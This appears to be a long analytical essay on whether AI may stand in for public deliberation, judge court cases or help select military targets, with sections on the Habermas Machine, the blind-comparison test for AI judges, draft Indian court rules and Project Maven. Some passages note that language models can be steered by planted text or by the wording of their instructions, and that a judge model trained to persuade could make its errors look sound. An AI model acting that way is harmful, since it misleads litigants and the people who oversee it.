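Suppose the city now buys an AI that can predict exactly what its residents would conclude if they talked. Before the council sets the income limit, the AI simulates a year of public meetings and predicts that 58% of residents would support €1,500 by the end. The council adopts this limit without holding any meetings. Revel and Pénigaud discuss a similar idea from Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), in which a computer called Multivac interviews a single "voter of the year" and then decides who should govern.

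The deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, is already a modest human version of this. A random sample of citizens answers questions, discusses the issue with good information and then answers the questions again. The result is meant to show what the whole public would think under better conditions. Lafont objects to treating the recommendations of such small groups as a guide for everyone else. When a group splits, an outsider has no more reason to assume that the majority shares her values than to assume that the minority does.

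A perfect simulation removes this difficulty because it predicts each resident's conclusion. Marta's neighbour could learn from it that she would have come to support €1,500. She would then have an excellent reason to expect the decision to match the one she would have made, so her deference would not be blind by Lafont's definition. If the simulation is still objectionable, that definition can't explain why.

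Revel and Pénigaud doubt that there is a single collective will for an AI to predict. Their example of seven voters can be applied to the income limit. Suppose four residents rank €1,400 first, €1,500 second and €1,600 third. Two prefer €1,500, then €1,600, then €1,400. One prefers €1,600, then €1,500, then €1,400. If each resident votes only for their first choice, €1,400 wins with four votes out of seven. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one, €1,500 wins by nine points to eight. Even an AI that correctly predicted every resident's ranking could not determine what the residents collectively want until somebody chose a counting method.

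The simulated meetings raise the same problem, since the result may depend on who speaks first, which evidence people see and how long they talk. Whoever sets these conditions could hide a value choice in them. But real meetings also depend on such conditions, and councils adopt rules of procedure to deal with them. Residents could approve rules for the simulation too, so the objection shows only that the simulation would need rules they have approved.

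A more serious problem is that the simulation is useful only if talking would change the result, and in that case it would be used to override what residents actually think. Suppose that 35% of residents support the €1,500 limit on the day the council acts. The city would then be imposing a limit that most residents oppose and telling them that they would have changed their minds. If 58% already supported it, the council could have held an ordinary vote without the simulation.

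A defender could say that considered opinions deserve more respect than hasty ones, and Lafont herself says that decisions should answer to considered public opinion. But nobody in the city holds the considered opinion yet. The residents get what they would have chosen without choosing it, like the employer in Slater's example whose assistant ordered the furniture she would have wanted. The reasons in the simulated debate may be excellent, but the residents have not heard them, so they can only obey. Revel and Pénigaud also warn that any body claiming to embody exactly what the people want can treat its opponents as resisting their own will.

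Lazar and Manuali have two related objections to AI systems that stand in for voters. They think it is valuable in itself for people to change their views after meeting those they disagree with, and a prediction can't bring that change about. They also question what grounds the losing side would have for accepting the result. After a vote, the losers can see the count and why they lost, but residents who are told they lost a simulated debate can only trust that the system got it right.

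The city could instead publish the simulated debate, let residents read the arguments and then ask them to vote. This is close to what Revel and Pénigaud recommend, since they think AI summaries of collective opinion should work like a compass, which helps a group find its way without prescribing the route. If the simulation is accurate, many residents should accept its conclusion once they read the arguments, so the city loses little except time by asking them. The published prediction might also sway some of them, as opinion polls may do. This remedy requires real people to consider the reasons and vote. It does not strictly require them to meet, although for most people, hearing from those they disagree with is probably the most reliable way to encounter reasons they would not have thought of.

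### The Habermas Machine

Real systems are far less ambitious. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published an experiment in *Science* that tested a system they called the Habermas Machine. Each participant wrote an opinion on a policy question. A language model used these opinions to draft several possible statements for the group. Another model, trained on people's past rankings, predicted how each participant would rank the drafts, and a voting rule selected a winner from the predicted rankings. Participants then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it.

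The study had 5,734 participants, according to P2P Foundation's *AI and the Cost of Democratic Coordination*, and they preferred the AI's group statements to those of human mediators. They also tended to see the AI's statements as more neutral and less biased, as the technology researcher Henrik Skaug Sætra notes in CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*.

Sætra finds the statistics sound but objects to calling the process deliberation. Participants interacted only with the machine. The researchers measured how far people agreed with the statements, but not whether they came to respect, trust or understand one another better. He thinks "consensus machine" might be a more accurate name. His criticism is a little severe, because participants did read and could respond to a statement that drew on other people's views. But Lafont's argument requires people to answer one another's objections, and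 nobody had to do that here.

Agreement with a statement can also mean less than it appears. Lazar and Manuali suspect that some AI-written statements are popular because they are vague enough to hide disagreement. Residents who want a limit of €1,400 and residents who want €1,600 could all endorse "a fair limit that reflects local rents", and the council would be no closer to choosing a number. Participants in such experiments also have little at stake and have usually agreed to be open-minded. Lazar and Manuali also discuss a "generative social choice" system, which wrote a small set of statements to represent a whole group. In that study, 84% of participants said the statement assigned to them captured their view excellently or exceptionally. This is impressive, but people might be harder to please if the statement were to become law.

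Later work has mostly treated AI as an aid to discussion among people. In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* (2026), Michael Henry Tessler, the lead researcher on the Habermas Machine, and ten others examine whether AI mediation could ease a "trilemma" between wide participation, political equality and meaningful deliberation. Citizens' assemblies, for example, offer good discussion but typically have only 50 to 200 members. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, propose that AI should prompt people to reflect, summarise thousands of contributions and moderate the exchange, but should not draw conclusions for anyone. Computing would then be the main cost of adding another participant.

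Even this supporting role gives a system considerable influence. If 20,000 residents each write a comment, nobody can read them all, so an algorithm has to choose which comments each resident sees. In *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, Grossi (2026) describes this as governing "who says what when" and compares the algorithms to the rules of order in a parliament. He points out that very little research exists on which algorithms such platforms should use. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) concludes that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern these tools well.

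Low, Duys and colleagues move further from human discussion in *Habermolt Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, where they study AI agents that deliberate on behalf of their users. They argue that these agents could greatly increase the number of people represented, but that they create new problems that researchers do not yet understand well.

### Keeping language models out of formal decisions

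Lazar and Manuali would keep language models out of the formal track but allow them in the informal one. They argue that a procedure for settling conflicts between people with opposed interests must be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge. On their view, a majority vote within constitutional limits that protect minorities meets these conditions, while a language model does not, because nobody can inspect how it gets from a thousand opinions to one conclusion, and someone who wanted a particular result could try to manipulate it with carefully written text. They think language models could do more good in the informal public sphere, by translating documents, helping people find information or filtering social media in ways that reduce polarisation.

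Part of this argument depends on the state of the technology, and they expect better systems could summarise public comments well enough to be useful to governments. The argument about fair procedures is more durable, since even a very capable model would be harder to check than a count of votes. But it applies mainly to choices between competing interests, and adding up Marta's income is not such a choice.

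AI may be at least as risky in the informal track as in the formal one. A model that filters what 300,000 residents read before an election could affect the result more than one that summarises a consultation for the council. Its influence would also be harder to notice, because no official decision would depend on it. Lazar and Manuali acknowledge that the two tracks have no sharp boundary between them.

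### Who gets heard

Some criticisms of deliberation have nothing to do with AI. In 1997 the political scientist Lynn Sanders argued that it favours people who speak confidently and argue in ways others recognise as reasonable. A resident who angrily tells the council about her eviction may have less influence than a landlord with a slide presentation. Enríquez and colleagues similarly argue that town halls favour people with time and rhetorical skill over working parents, shift workers and non-native speakers.

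AI could reduce this disadvantage. Someone who finds it hard to write could dictate her experience and receive a clear submission in the official language. A summary that gives equal attention to every comment might also be fairer than a meeting where six people do most of the talking. But angry testimony may lose something when a model turns it into a polite paragraph. Enríquez and colleagues also warn that language models' summaries often underrepresent minority views.

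Another criticism is that deliberative democrats underestimate organised power. On this view, people seldom form political opinions alone or change them after one good discussion. They act through parties, unions, churches and campaigns, which bargain with one another for years. Groups that lose accept the result because they expect another chance to win, and an online discussion between strangers does not give them one.

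The American rule for allocating donated kidneys is a good example. In *Voices in the Code* (2022), David Robinson describes how doctors and scientists at first dominated the debate over a new allocation algorithm, but then had to share it with patients and donors' families, who had different ideas of what was fair. The participants took a decade to reach a compromise, and not everyone was happy with it. They reasoned with one another, but it also mattered that they were organised and kept meeting, and that the doctors could not ignore the patients.

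This criticism is a further reason to distrust the perfect simulation. The simulation could reproduce every argument that a tenants' union would make, but not the union's ability to organise a protest or campaign against a councillor. Without that kind of pressure, a council that ignores good arguments has no reason to stop, because nobody can penalise it. A deliberative democrat might still welcome the loss, since good arguments should count for more than numbers or money, but Lafont's broad view of deliberation includes protest and so allows such pressure.

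### What citizens need to discuss

The most obvious objection to the deliberative argument is that citizens never discuss most public decisions. Suppose Marta's city decides 20,000 benefit applications a year. If residents discussed each one for ten minutes, they would need more than nine hours a day, every day of the year. Legislatures delegate such decisions to agencies, which delegate them to caseworkers. If legitimacy required public deliberation on each decision, no modern state would be legitimate, whether or not it used AI.

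Lafont does not hold this view. She says she has no objection to delegation and is not arguing for direct democracy. Deliberative democrats can naturally reply that citizens and their representatives must deliberate publicly about the general rules and who may apply them, but not about each case. Marta's neighbours should be able to argue about the income limit and whether the agency may use an AI at all, but they don't need to discuss Marta and should not read her payslips.

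With this reply, the deliberative argument supports the authorisation claim more than the official-deliberation claim. If the residents debated the two pages and the council approved the system after hearing them, the argument gives no reason why an official must read Marta's file. The argument concerns how people justify laws to one another, so it applies to an individual decision only through the law behind that decision.

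Citizens can authorise a decision-maker and still have too little influence over its decisions. On Lafont's reading, the political scientist Jane Mansbridge assumes that citizens do not defer blindly if they have authorised the decision-maker and can withdraw that authority. Lafont disagrees, because citizens could authorise a dictator and keep the right to dismiss him without their country being a democracy. She thinks people need continuing influence over the content of decisions, and some reason to expect that those decisions will reflect their interests and values.

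A single vote to "use AI for rent support" would therefore not be enough. The council would have to say what the system may decide and by which standards, and residents would need a way to reopen the question when they saw the results. These requirements are harder to meet when a rule leaves more open to interpretation. Whoever decides what "exceptional hardship" means for a thousand families is also making policy, so deciding cases becomes harder to distinguish from setting rules.

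### Delegating to an agency or to an AI

Human officials interpret vague rules every day, and most people accept this. Revel and Pénigaud argue that an AI is different because it cannot answer for its choices. A public body can take a position and keep to it, so citizens know what to expect, whereas a language model can produce a plausible justification for almost anything.

That would matter most if the AI replaced the agency. If the agency keeps its director, the council can question her about the system's decisions as it would about a junior caseworker's. But she can answer only if she can find out how the system interprets "exceptional hardship" and change that interpretation.

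In one respect, the council might have more control over an AI than over caseworkers. Before approving the system, the council could run it on 500 invented families and publish the results. Residents could see that it would help a woman who had just left a violent partner but not a man with large gambling debts, and argue about whether that was right. Nobody can test forty caseworkers so thoroughly before they start. The results would give residents what Lafont asks for, a reason to expect decisions that reflect their values. But the council would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier updated the system.

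The right to withdraw authority may also be harder to use when an AI holds that authority. A council that dislikes how an agency interprets a rule can replace the director and keep the staff. But if the agency has dismissed its caseworkers and nobody else knows how to process an application, the council can use its legal power to end the AI's authority only by stopping the payments.

The difference is greatest when the same system works on both of Habermas's tracks. Suppose the city's AI decides hardship claims, answers residents' questions about the rules, and summarises their complaints for the council. Public opinion is supposed to control the AI, but residents would form their opinions partly from its answers, and councillors would learn of those opinions only from its summaries. Agencies have always tried to influence what the public thinks of them, but they rarely control both what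 people hear about them and what politicians hear from the public. Habermas worried about a political system that becomes "largely self-programming". The city could reduce the risk by having a different supplier produce the summaries and letting journalists and tenants' groups read the original complaints.

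## Whether a court's judgment must be made by a person

Most deliberative democrats accept that citizens can settle a rule together and leave someone else to apply it to individual cases. In a court, a judge does this by hearing both sides, finding the facts, deciding what the law requires and issuing an order that the state will enforce. Some philosophers and lawyers think only a person may judge cases, even if an AI would get more of them right.

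Three invented cases can test their arguments. Pavel contests a €60 parking fine because he believes his ticket was still valid. Ana and Luis have separated, and each wants their eight-year-old daughter to live with them. A jury has convicted Viktor of murder, and the court must choose between a life sentence and a shorter one. The accuracy assumption is clear in Pavel's case, because a photograph and a timestamp settle whether his ticket was valid. In the other two cases, it makes sense only if questions about custody and sentencing have right answers, as Dworkin thought. We can suppose that they do, and that the AI finds those answers at least as often as a judge would.

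### Bearing the weight

In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), Susienka argues that handing grave decisions to AI risks degrading human dignity, even when human experts would have decided the same way. She relies on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, which people deserve simply because they are moral agents. Her argument has four steps:

1. Everyone is entitled to recognition respect.
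2. When a decision could change someone's life, and a judge or doctor has special duties to that person, respect requires a moral agent to bear the weight of the decision.
3. An AI cannot do this, because it has no self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability.
4. Leaving such a decision to an AI therefore wrongs the person, even if the decision is correct.

A judge bears the weight of Viktor's sentence only if she endorses it as her own decision about him, knowing what it will do to his life. A clerk who reads out the AI's sentence has not done this. Susienka's complaint remains even when there is no mistake, so her main worry is not that nobody could take the blame for one.

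She limits the argument to grave decisions, which she thinks are most likely to concern liberty, health and relationships. The argument therefore covers Viktor's sentence and the dispute over Ana and Luis's daughter, but not Pavel's fine.

Susienka thinks Viktor deserves to have someone who appreciates the stakes both decide his sentence and communicate it to him. Some everyday practices support the second requirement. Armies send an officer to tell a family that a soldier has died, although a letter would be just as accurate, and most people would find the letter disrespectful. The army's practice doesn't support the first requirement, because the officer only delivers the news. A court could copy the army by letting an AI choose Viktor's sentence and having a judge explain it to him in person, which Susienka would reject.

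Human judges may also fail to give the recognition Susienka asks for. A judge who has sentenced people for twenty years may feel nothing as she sends Viktor to prison, and neither he nor an appeal court can tell. A right to a human judge would then guarantee him only a judge who is capable of recognising him. If Susienka is right about AI, that is still more than an AI can offer, but a judge who despises him might be worse than a machine with no attitude to him.

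Her supporting objection that an AI would judge people by their postcode or their parents' actions is weaker. She adds that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability, which is too strong. A doctor who knows that a treatment works for 90% of similar patients knows something useful about the next one. Human judges also rely on what usually happens, and a language model can read Viktor's whole file.

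Susienka also argues that handing over decisions harms the people who hand them over. A judge who must impose a harsh sentence herself has a reason to keep asking whether the law should be so harsh. Susienka draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought that democracies start to break down when people lose a sense of "effective responsibility" for their society. The argument may well be right, but it concerns long-term effects and would need evidence that judges' discomfort leads to better laws.

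She allows exceptions, since a country might reasonably use AI when the alternative is long delay, and people who have suffered from biased courts might prefer an AI judge. She thinks public deliberation should settle which decisions people have a right to have made by a human. Her position therefore combines the official-deliberation claim, for the gravest cases, with the authorisation claim, for deciding which cases those are.

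### Judges who could be defendants

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), look for a defence of human judgment that will hold up as technology improves, and they base it on equality. They argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgment themselves. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts a neighbour knows that a neighbour might one day convict her, so equals are judging one another. Because an AI cannot go to prison or lose custody of a child, they conclude that the legal system will not be ready for AI judges until AIs can also be defendants.

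As stated, this argument does not depend on how serious the case is, so it applies to Pavel's parking fine as much as to Viktor's sentence. The judge presumably drives and could get the same ticket. Few people would insist on human judges in parking cases for this reason, so a supporter of the argument needs another reason to treat small cases differently.

The argument also counts against some human courts. An immigration judge who is a citizen cannot normally face deportation, and an adult judge can no longer come before a youth court. If role-reversibility were a strict requirement, these courts would be illegitimate too. Perhaps the judge need only be subject to the law in general. That would exclude a king who is above the law, but it would not guarantee that the judge could ever be in the defendant's position.

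A supporter of AI judges can reply that legislators could meet the requirement instead. If they adopt an AI judge for everyone, any of them may one day come before it, so they have a reason to make its rules bearable. This reply is good in Pavel's case, because the legislators wrote the whole rule, but much less convincing in the custody case. No legislator has decided how to weigh Ana's new job in another city against Luis's long working hours, so the AI would have a power over Ana and Luis that no equal of theirs had exercised.

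### Owning the reasons

Viktor might accept that his judge need not feel anything or be at any risk of prison, and still want someone to answer for his sentence. Software can explain a decision. Answering for it also requires someone who had those reasons, will defend them, and will admit it if they turn out to be bad. This argument from answerability runs roughly as follows:

1. A court order is an act of the state against a particular person, who is entitled to an answer from whoever is responsible for it.
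2. An official can answer for an order only if the reasons for it are her own.
3. An AI can generate reasons, but it holds no office and has nothing to lose if the reasons are bad.
4. An office-holder must therefore own the reasons for each order.

The last step does not quite follow, because an official can sometimes adopt the reasons for thousands of orders at once. The head of a parking tribunal can say, "We uphold the fine when the photograph was taken after the ticket expired", and defend that rule for Pavel and everyone else. Nobody can do this for the custody order, because the reasons for it might include the girl's attachment to her school or something she told a social worker, which an official who has not read the file does not know.

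The argument from answerability therefore depends on how particular the reasons are to the case, whereas Susienka's depends on how grave the decision is. The two arguments lead to different conclusions if the law makes a life sentence mandatory for murder. Once the jury has convicted Viktor, the judge has no reasons of her own to add, and the legislature must answer for the length of the sentence. Yet Susienka would want a human to make this decision more than almost any other.

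American courts have sometimes required reasons specific to a case without requiring that a person provide them. In *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Katyal describes a West Virginia woman with severe developmental disabilities. After a contractor began using a secret algorithm, her public health funding fell from $130,000 to $72,000, too little for her to stay in the family home. A federal court agreed that this threatened her right to due process, because the contractor had not disclosed the algorithm's factors or given an "individualized rationale". An AI that gave such a rationale might have satisfied the court on this point, but answerability also requires someone to take responsibility for the rationale.

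It does not require that person to write the reasons. Posner and Saran (2025), in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, summarise their own research in a text that the AI model Claude wrote and they lightly edited. They disclosed this and published it under their names, so a reader who finds a mistake can hold them to it. A judge could adopt an AI's draft in the same way if she had examined it and agreed with it. (How much examination is enough is a separate question.)

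Juries make it hard to use all these arguments together. American jurors usually give no reasons for a verdict, and nobody can make them defend it afterwards. They are close to the ideal for role-reversibility but fall well short on answerability. A professional judge publishes reasons and answers to an appeal court, but is much less likely than a juror to resemble the defendant in income, age or background. If both kinds of trial are legitimate, role-reversibility and answerability can't both be strict requirements. They may be different ways of respecting the person on trial, and a court may need only one of them.

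### Judging the opinion instead of the judge

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the American legal scholar Eugene Volokh argues that we should assess an AI judge by its written opinions, not by what happens inside it. Suppose a panel of experienced lawyers reads opinions on the same cases by human judges and an AI, without knowing who wrote which. If the AI's opinions persuade them at least as well as those of the average human judge, Volokh thinks we should be willing to accept it as a judge.

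This is close to how lawyers already assess judges, since nobody can observe a judge's thoughts. It also raises a problem for Susienka. If wisdom and compassion matter in sentencing, they should affect what a judge writes about Viktor, and readers should be able to notice when they are missing. If readers cannot, Volokh can ask what Viktor has lost.

But a persuasive opinion may be wrong, since a skilled advocate can write one for either parent in the custody case by choosing which facts to mention. Human judges can do this too, but a company that trained an AI to pass Volokh's test would be training it to persuade, which includes making its mistakes look reasonable. The panel would need to check each opinion against the full record, and preferably also read the best opinion for the other side.

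The blind comparison of texts also cannot settle disagreements about values that would remain even if the AI wrote a perfect opinion. Susienka can accept that the AI's text is identical to a good judge's and still object that nobody took responsibility for applying it to Viktor. Volokh can reply that he finds this loss small compared with the benefit of more accurate sentencing.

### A right to a human decision

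Aziz Huq, another American legal scholar, is sceptical of a general right to a human decision, although Susienka lists him as an advocate of one. His article *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) considers whether such a right would make decisions more accurate overall, whether individuals need it to take part and receive reasons, whether machine decisions are too poorly reasoned or too little tailored to the individual, and whether they harm other people. He finds that none of these concerns justifies a general right, and would usually prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

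A risk score is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. If an AI gives 100 defendants a 20% chance of missing their trial, about 20 should miss it. A defendant treated badly by the system could then ask a court to examine its record. This may protect defendants better than relying on a tired judge who has no such record.

Huq's proposal works best for predictions whose results people can observe. It does little for Ana and Luis, because they will never learn how their daughter's life would have gone with the other parent. His conclusion also concerns a general right, so it leaves room for a narrow right in grave cases, which is all Susienka asks for.

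### Years without a judgment

Many litigants would be choosing between an AI and a long wait for a human judge, though people who insist on a human judge usually compare only the judge and the AI. *Fifty-Seven Million Cases*, by the technology blogger rawveg (2026), reports that more than 56 million cases are pending in India and that people may wait years or even decades for a hearing.

Suppose a court receives 1,200 cases a year and its judges can decide 1,000. After ten years, 2,000 cases are waiting, and a new one takes about two years to reach a judge. If Ana and Luis's daughter lives with Luis during that time, she will be ten by the hearing, with friends and a school near his home. A sensible judge may hesitate to move her. The delay will have largely determined the outcome without anyone deliberating about whether it should.

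The objection is serious because delay can defeat the purposes of all three arguments. A judge who has not yet opened the file shows Ana no recognition and gives her no reasons. A country could hire more judges, and Susienka worries that using AI to deal with delay would weaken the incentive to hire them. That fear is reasonable, but acting on it would make Ana wait for the sake of a better court system that she may never use.

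Giving simple cases to an AI would also help people whose cases still go to a judge. If 300 of the 1,200 new cases were like Pavel's, the judges would have 900 to decide and could start to reduce the queue, but at 100 cases a year, clearing it would take 20 years. The gain would probably be smaller than this, because parking cases take less of a judge's time than custody disputes.

A court could also let people choose between an AI now and a judge later. Pavel might choose the AI, or wait if he distrusted it. The choice is harder to offer in the custody dispute, because Luis gains from every month of delay and would refuse the AI. If Ana alone could choose it, Luis would lose his human judge without agreeing to it. As a compromise, the AI could issue a temporary order that a judge must reconsider within a fixed time. That would meet Ana's most urgent need, although the order would also influence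 where the girl settles.

### Language models as judges

Experiments with actual judges suggest that an accurate AI would also decide differently from them. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 American federal judges had already decided in an experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn. The appeal was based on a real case from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Posner and Saran varied whether the defendant was sympathetic, which should have made no difference to the legal question, and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent, meaning earlier rulings on the same point.

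The precedent had no detectable effect on the human judges' decisions, but they upheld one defendant's conviction 45 percentage points more often than the other's. Their written reasons discussed precedent and policy but not the defendants' personal characteristics. This is a problem for the answerability argument, because the judges signed reasons that apparently left out an important influence on their decisions. However, only about eight of the 31 judges decided each of the four versions of the case, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

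GPT-4o did the reverse. The precedent strongly affected its decisions, and the defendant's character did not. Law students had behaved the same way. Posner and Saran tried various instructions to make it decide more like the judges, but none worked. They call it a formalist judge, one that applies the legal rules and disregards everything else.

GPT-4o did better than the judges by the usual standards of legal education. Norton and Rapoport (2025), in *I'll Be the Judge of That!*, quote Posner and Saran's suggestion that a judge's willingness to depart from the rules may be a strength. On that view, the model's resemblance to students counts against it, because students know the rules but have not yet learned when a rule produces a bad result. The experiment shows that the two groups differ, but not which view is right. Someone must decide what good judging is before calling either group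 accurate.

Posner and Saran later repeated the exercise with a newer model, GPT-5, in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), using a car accident case that 61 federal judges had decided in another experiment. The accident involved more than one state, so the court had to choose which state's law applied. Some versions of the case gave a firm rule for choosing, and others gave a looser standard that required judgment. GPT-5 made no errors under either. The judges made errors under both and seemed to do somewhat better with the rule, although that difference was not statistically significant. Which state's law governs an accident is a technical question, so the result is better evidence about cases like Pavel's than about decisions on where a child should live.

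A broader set of six experiments, covering about 50,000 decisions, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. People tended to balance the law against what seemed fair, while the models mostly followed one or the other. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored fairness, and when told to decide fairly, they disregarded the law. Asking them to consider sympathy for the litigants made them only somewhat less rigid. Their decisions also varied much less than people's did.

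Sentencing should be consistent, because Viktor's punishment should not depend on which judge is free. But if an instruction can switch a model from applying the law to deciding by fairness, whoever writes the instruction chooses the standard for everyone. The choice of supplier may matter as much. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports 158,388 decisions in which five AI systems advised whether to break a contract when a better offer arrived and full compensation was possible. In one basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. The models were advising, not judging, but a court that adopted either one would need to know how that model treats contracts.

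Newer models have since overtaken the ones used in these experiments, and a future model may balance law and fairness as well as a good judge does. In the lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner says he thinks AI is unlikely to replace human judges soon.

### Where courts draw the line

Legal rules on AI in courts require a person to decide, but for different reasons. Recital 61 of the European Union's AI Act treats AI that helps judges research facts, interpret the law or apply it to a case as high-risk because of possible bias, error and opacity. These problems would disappear if the AI were accurate and explainable, but the recital also states that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity", with no exception for systems that have overcome them. It mentions judicial independence, which fits answerability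 better than the other two arguments, since an independent judge decides for her own reasons. A recital only guides the interpretation of a law and creates no duties by itself, and "human-driven" could cover quite different amounts of thought.

In 2023 a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, had to decide whether an autistic child's family should pay fees for the child's therapy. He put several questions to ChatGPT and included its answers in his ruling for the family. In judgment T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court found that he had not handed over his role, because he had reached and reasoned his decision before he consulted ChatGPT. It held that AI must not replace human reasoning in judging, and that judges must be open about using it and check what it produces. The court's finding rests almost entirely on answerability, since the ruling was acceptable because the reasons were already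 the judge's own. The case would have been harder if he had consulted ChatGPT first and then found its answer convincing.

The most detailed of these rules are the Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026), published on 3 June. They would make AI "strictly subservient to human judgment and judicial authority". No court could reach a judgment, order or finding of fact through an algorithm alone. An AI's output on guilt or sentence would be advisory, and a judge would have to evaluate the matter independently.

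The draft holds only the officer who makes an AI-assisted decision accountable for it. That officer could not excuse a plainly wrong or illegal decision by pointing to the AI's output, its opacity or its invented facts. This is again mostly answerability. But the draft also lets an officer skip checking an AI's output if she gives written reasons. She would then be accountable for something she had not examined, and so liable for a decision without having her own reasons for it. Susienka quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's description of people in this position as "moral crumple zones", who absorb the blame for systems they only partly control. The separate rule on independent evaluation should prevent this in judgments and sentences, if judges follow it.

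The draft also bans risk scores in court processes, including for bail, reoffending and the credibility of witnesses. Answerability does not require such a ban, because a judge could consider a score and still answer for her decision. Even accurate scores would stay banned, since no authority may relax the rule. The ban is closer to Susienka's objection to treating a person as a data point, though concern about bias could also explain it. It could keep a defendant in jail because the judge was not allowed to see an accurate score that would have shown he was safe to release.

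The draft favours AI for everything short of deciding. It presumes that courts should adopt AI responsibly, and would require them to look for systems that reduce delay. With approval and supervision, they could use it for scheduling, transcription, translation and legal research. This could help people in Ana's position, though only by giving judges more time. Forbes India's *India's AI court regulations put judicial accountability first* defends the draft by arguing that legitimacy, more than raw accuracy, lets a court adopt a new tool and have the public accept the results. This claim concerns perceived legitimacy, and it might be true even if none of the moral arguments were.

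According to The Indian Express' *Inside SC's proposed regulations for AI use in courts* (2026), India's proposed rules for AI use in courts would take effect in the Supreme Court when the Chief Justice of India announces a date, and in each High Court and the courts below it when that High Court's chief justice does. Courts would have to tell the parties when AI had materially assisted in their case, which would make challenges easier.

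The draft's definition of a judicial decision includes small disputes, so a person would have to decide Pavel's case if it came before an Indian court. Of the three arguments, only role-reversibility would clearly require that, and none of these rules cites it. A simpler explanation is that a court cannot easily tell in advance which small cases will be difficult. A legislature that wanted AI to handle parking fines could give them to an agency instead and let any dissatisfied driver appeal to a judge.

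## Security decisions made in secret and at speed

A driver can appeal against a parking fine because the city gives its reasons, the payment can wait, and a court can order a refund. A military strike usually has none of these features. The reasons may come from an informant or a satellite that the government will not discuss. If a mobile launcher is going to fire at a town in twelve minutes and a careful review takes twenty, people will die before the review ends. Nobody can reverse a strike that hits the wrong building.

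The people a strike affects are also usually foreigners. A legislature can decide which of its country's officials may order the strike, but the families living near the target had no vote. They depend mainly on the law of war, which forbids attacks on civilians and attacks in which the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Even a very accurate AI would not remove the need for judgment. It might correctly predict that a strike on a command post would kill four civilians living nearby, but whether four deaths are excessive is a matter of interpretation.

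### Assessments, targets and the use of force

An intelligence assessment estimates what is happening or likely to happen, such as whether a building is a barracks or whether an army will keep fighting. Analysts often have time to argue and record their dissent. AI can contribute in ways that have little to do with aiming weapons. In Ukraine, American officers used AI to analyse social media for signs that local people were losing the will to resist Russia, the reporter Katrina Manson told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*.

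Target selection means choosing what to attack and with which weapon. The time to make these choices is shortest when the target is moving. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a conversation with a former Pentagon adviser, Manson explains that the boundary between intelligence and target selection can be thin. In 2022, American officers gave the Ukrainians locations but called them "points of information", to stay just short of the legal definition of a target. Sometimes the Ukrainians acted on a location within seconds.

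The side that starts a war seldom has to decide in an emergency whether to fight and for what purpose. The United States and Israel chose when to attack Iran in February 2026, so lack of time is a poor reason for leaving deliberation out of the decision to use force. Targeting software doesn't address whether or why to fight. Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat, told O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that these systems mainly generate as many valuable targets as possible. He thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

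### What Maven does

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon attempt to find objects in drone video that analysts had no time to watch. It produced the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform whose main contractor is the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the platform is used. AI models mark possible targets in satellite or drone images with yellow boxes on the user's screen. The user selects a target, and the software compares the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user then chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result. In 2024, CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* described a version in which the software sent the strike request up the chain of command for approval.

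Language models were added to Maven later. According to Manson, they speed up the steps after targets are found in the images, but do not find the targets themselves. The platform has spread quickly. The Pentagon's AI chief said that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). In October 2026 the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

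American leaders often say that there will always be a human in the loop, but Manson points out that Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which could mean only supervision. Maven's developers counted six points in the decision cycle where a person acted. According to her reporting from 2023 and 2024, computers had replaced people at three of these points, and the person had become a supervisor at a fourth. A commander still made the final decision to strike.

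Much less is public about the war in Iran. US Central Command has confirmed that it uses several AI tools, though it has not named Maven. Manson has reported that the tools include Maven and Anthropic's model Claude. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). The public does not know how many of the targets AI identified, how often it was wrong or how long anyone spent checking.

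### Where the figure of 5,000 comes from

Many accounts say that Maven increased American targeting from under 100 targets a day to 5,000 or more. The figure comes from Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026) and an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced Maven's image-recognition models. According to CSIS, the official claimed that computer vision made targeting ten times as fast and that language models then made it five times faster again. If the starting point was 100 targets a day, the result would be 5,000.

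Accounts differ on what happens to the 5,000 targets. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), based on an interview with Manson, says the system could "process" that many. A Verge article reposted by techyes says the technology allows the United States to hit that many. Savage Minds' *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here* goes further, saying output rose to more than 5,000 a day during the Iran war.

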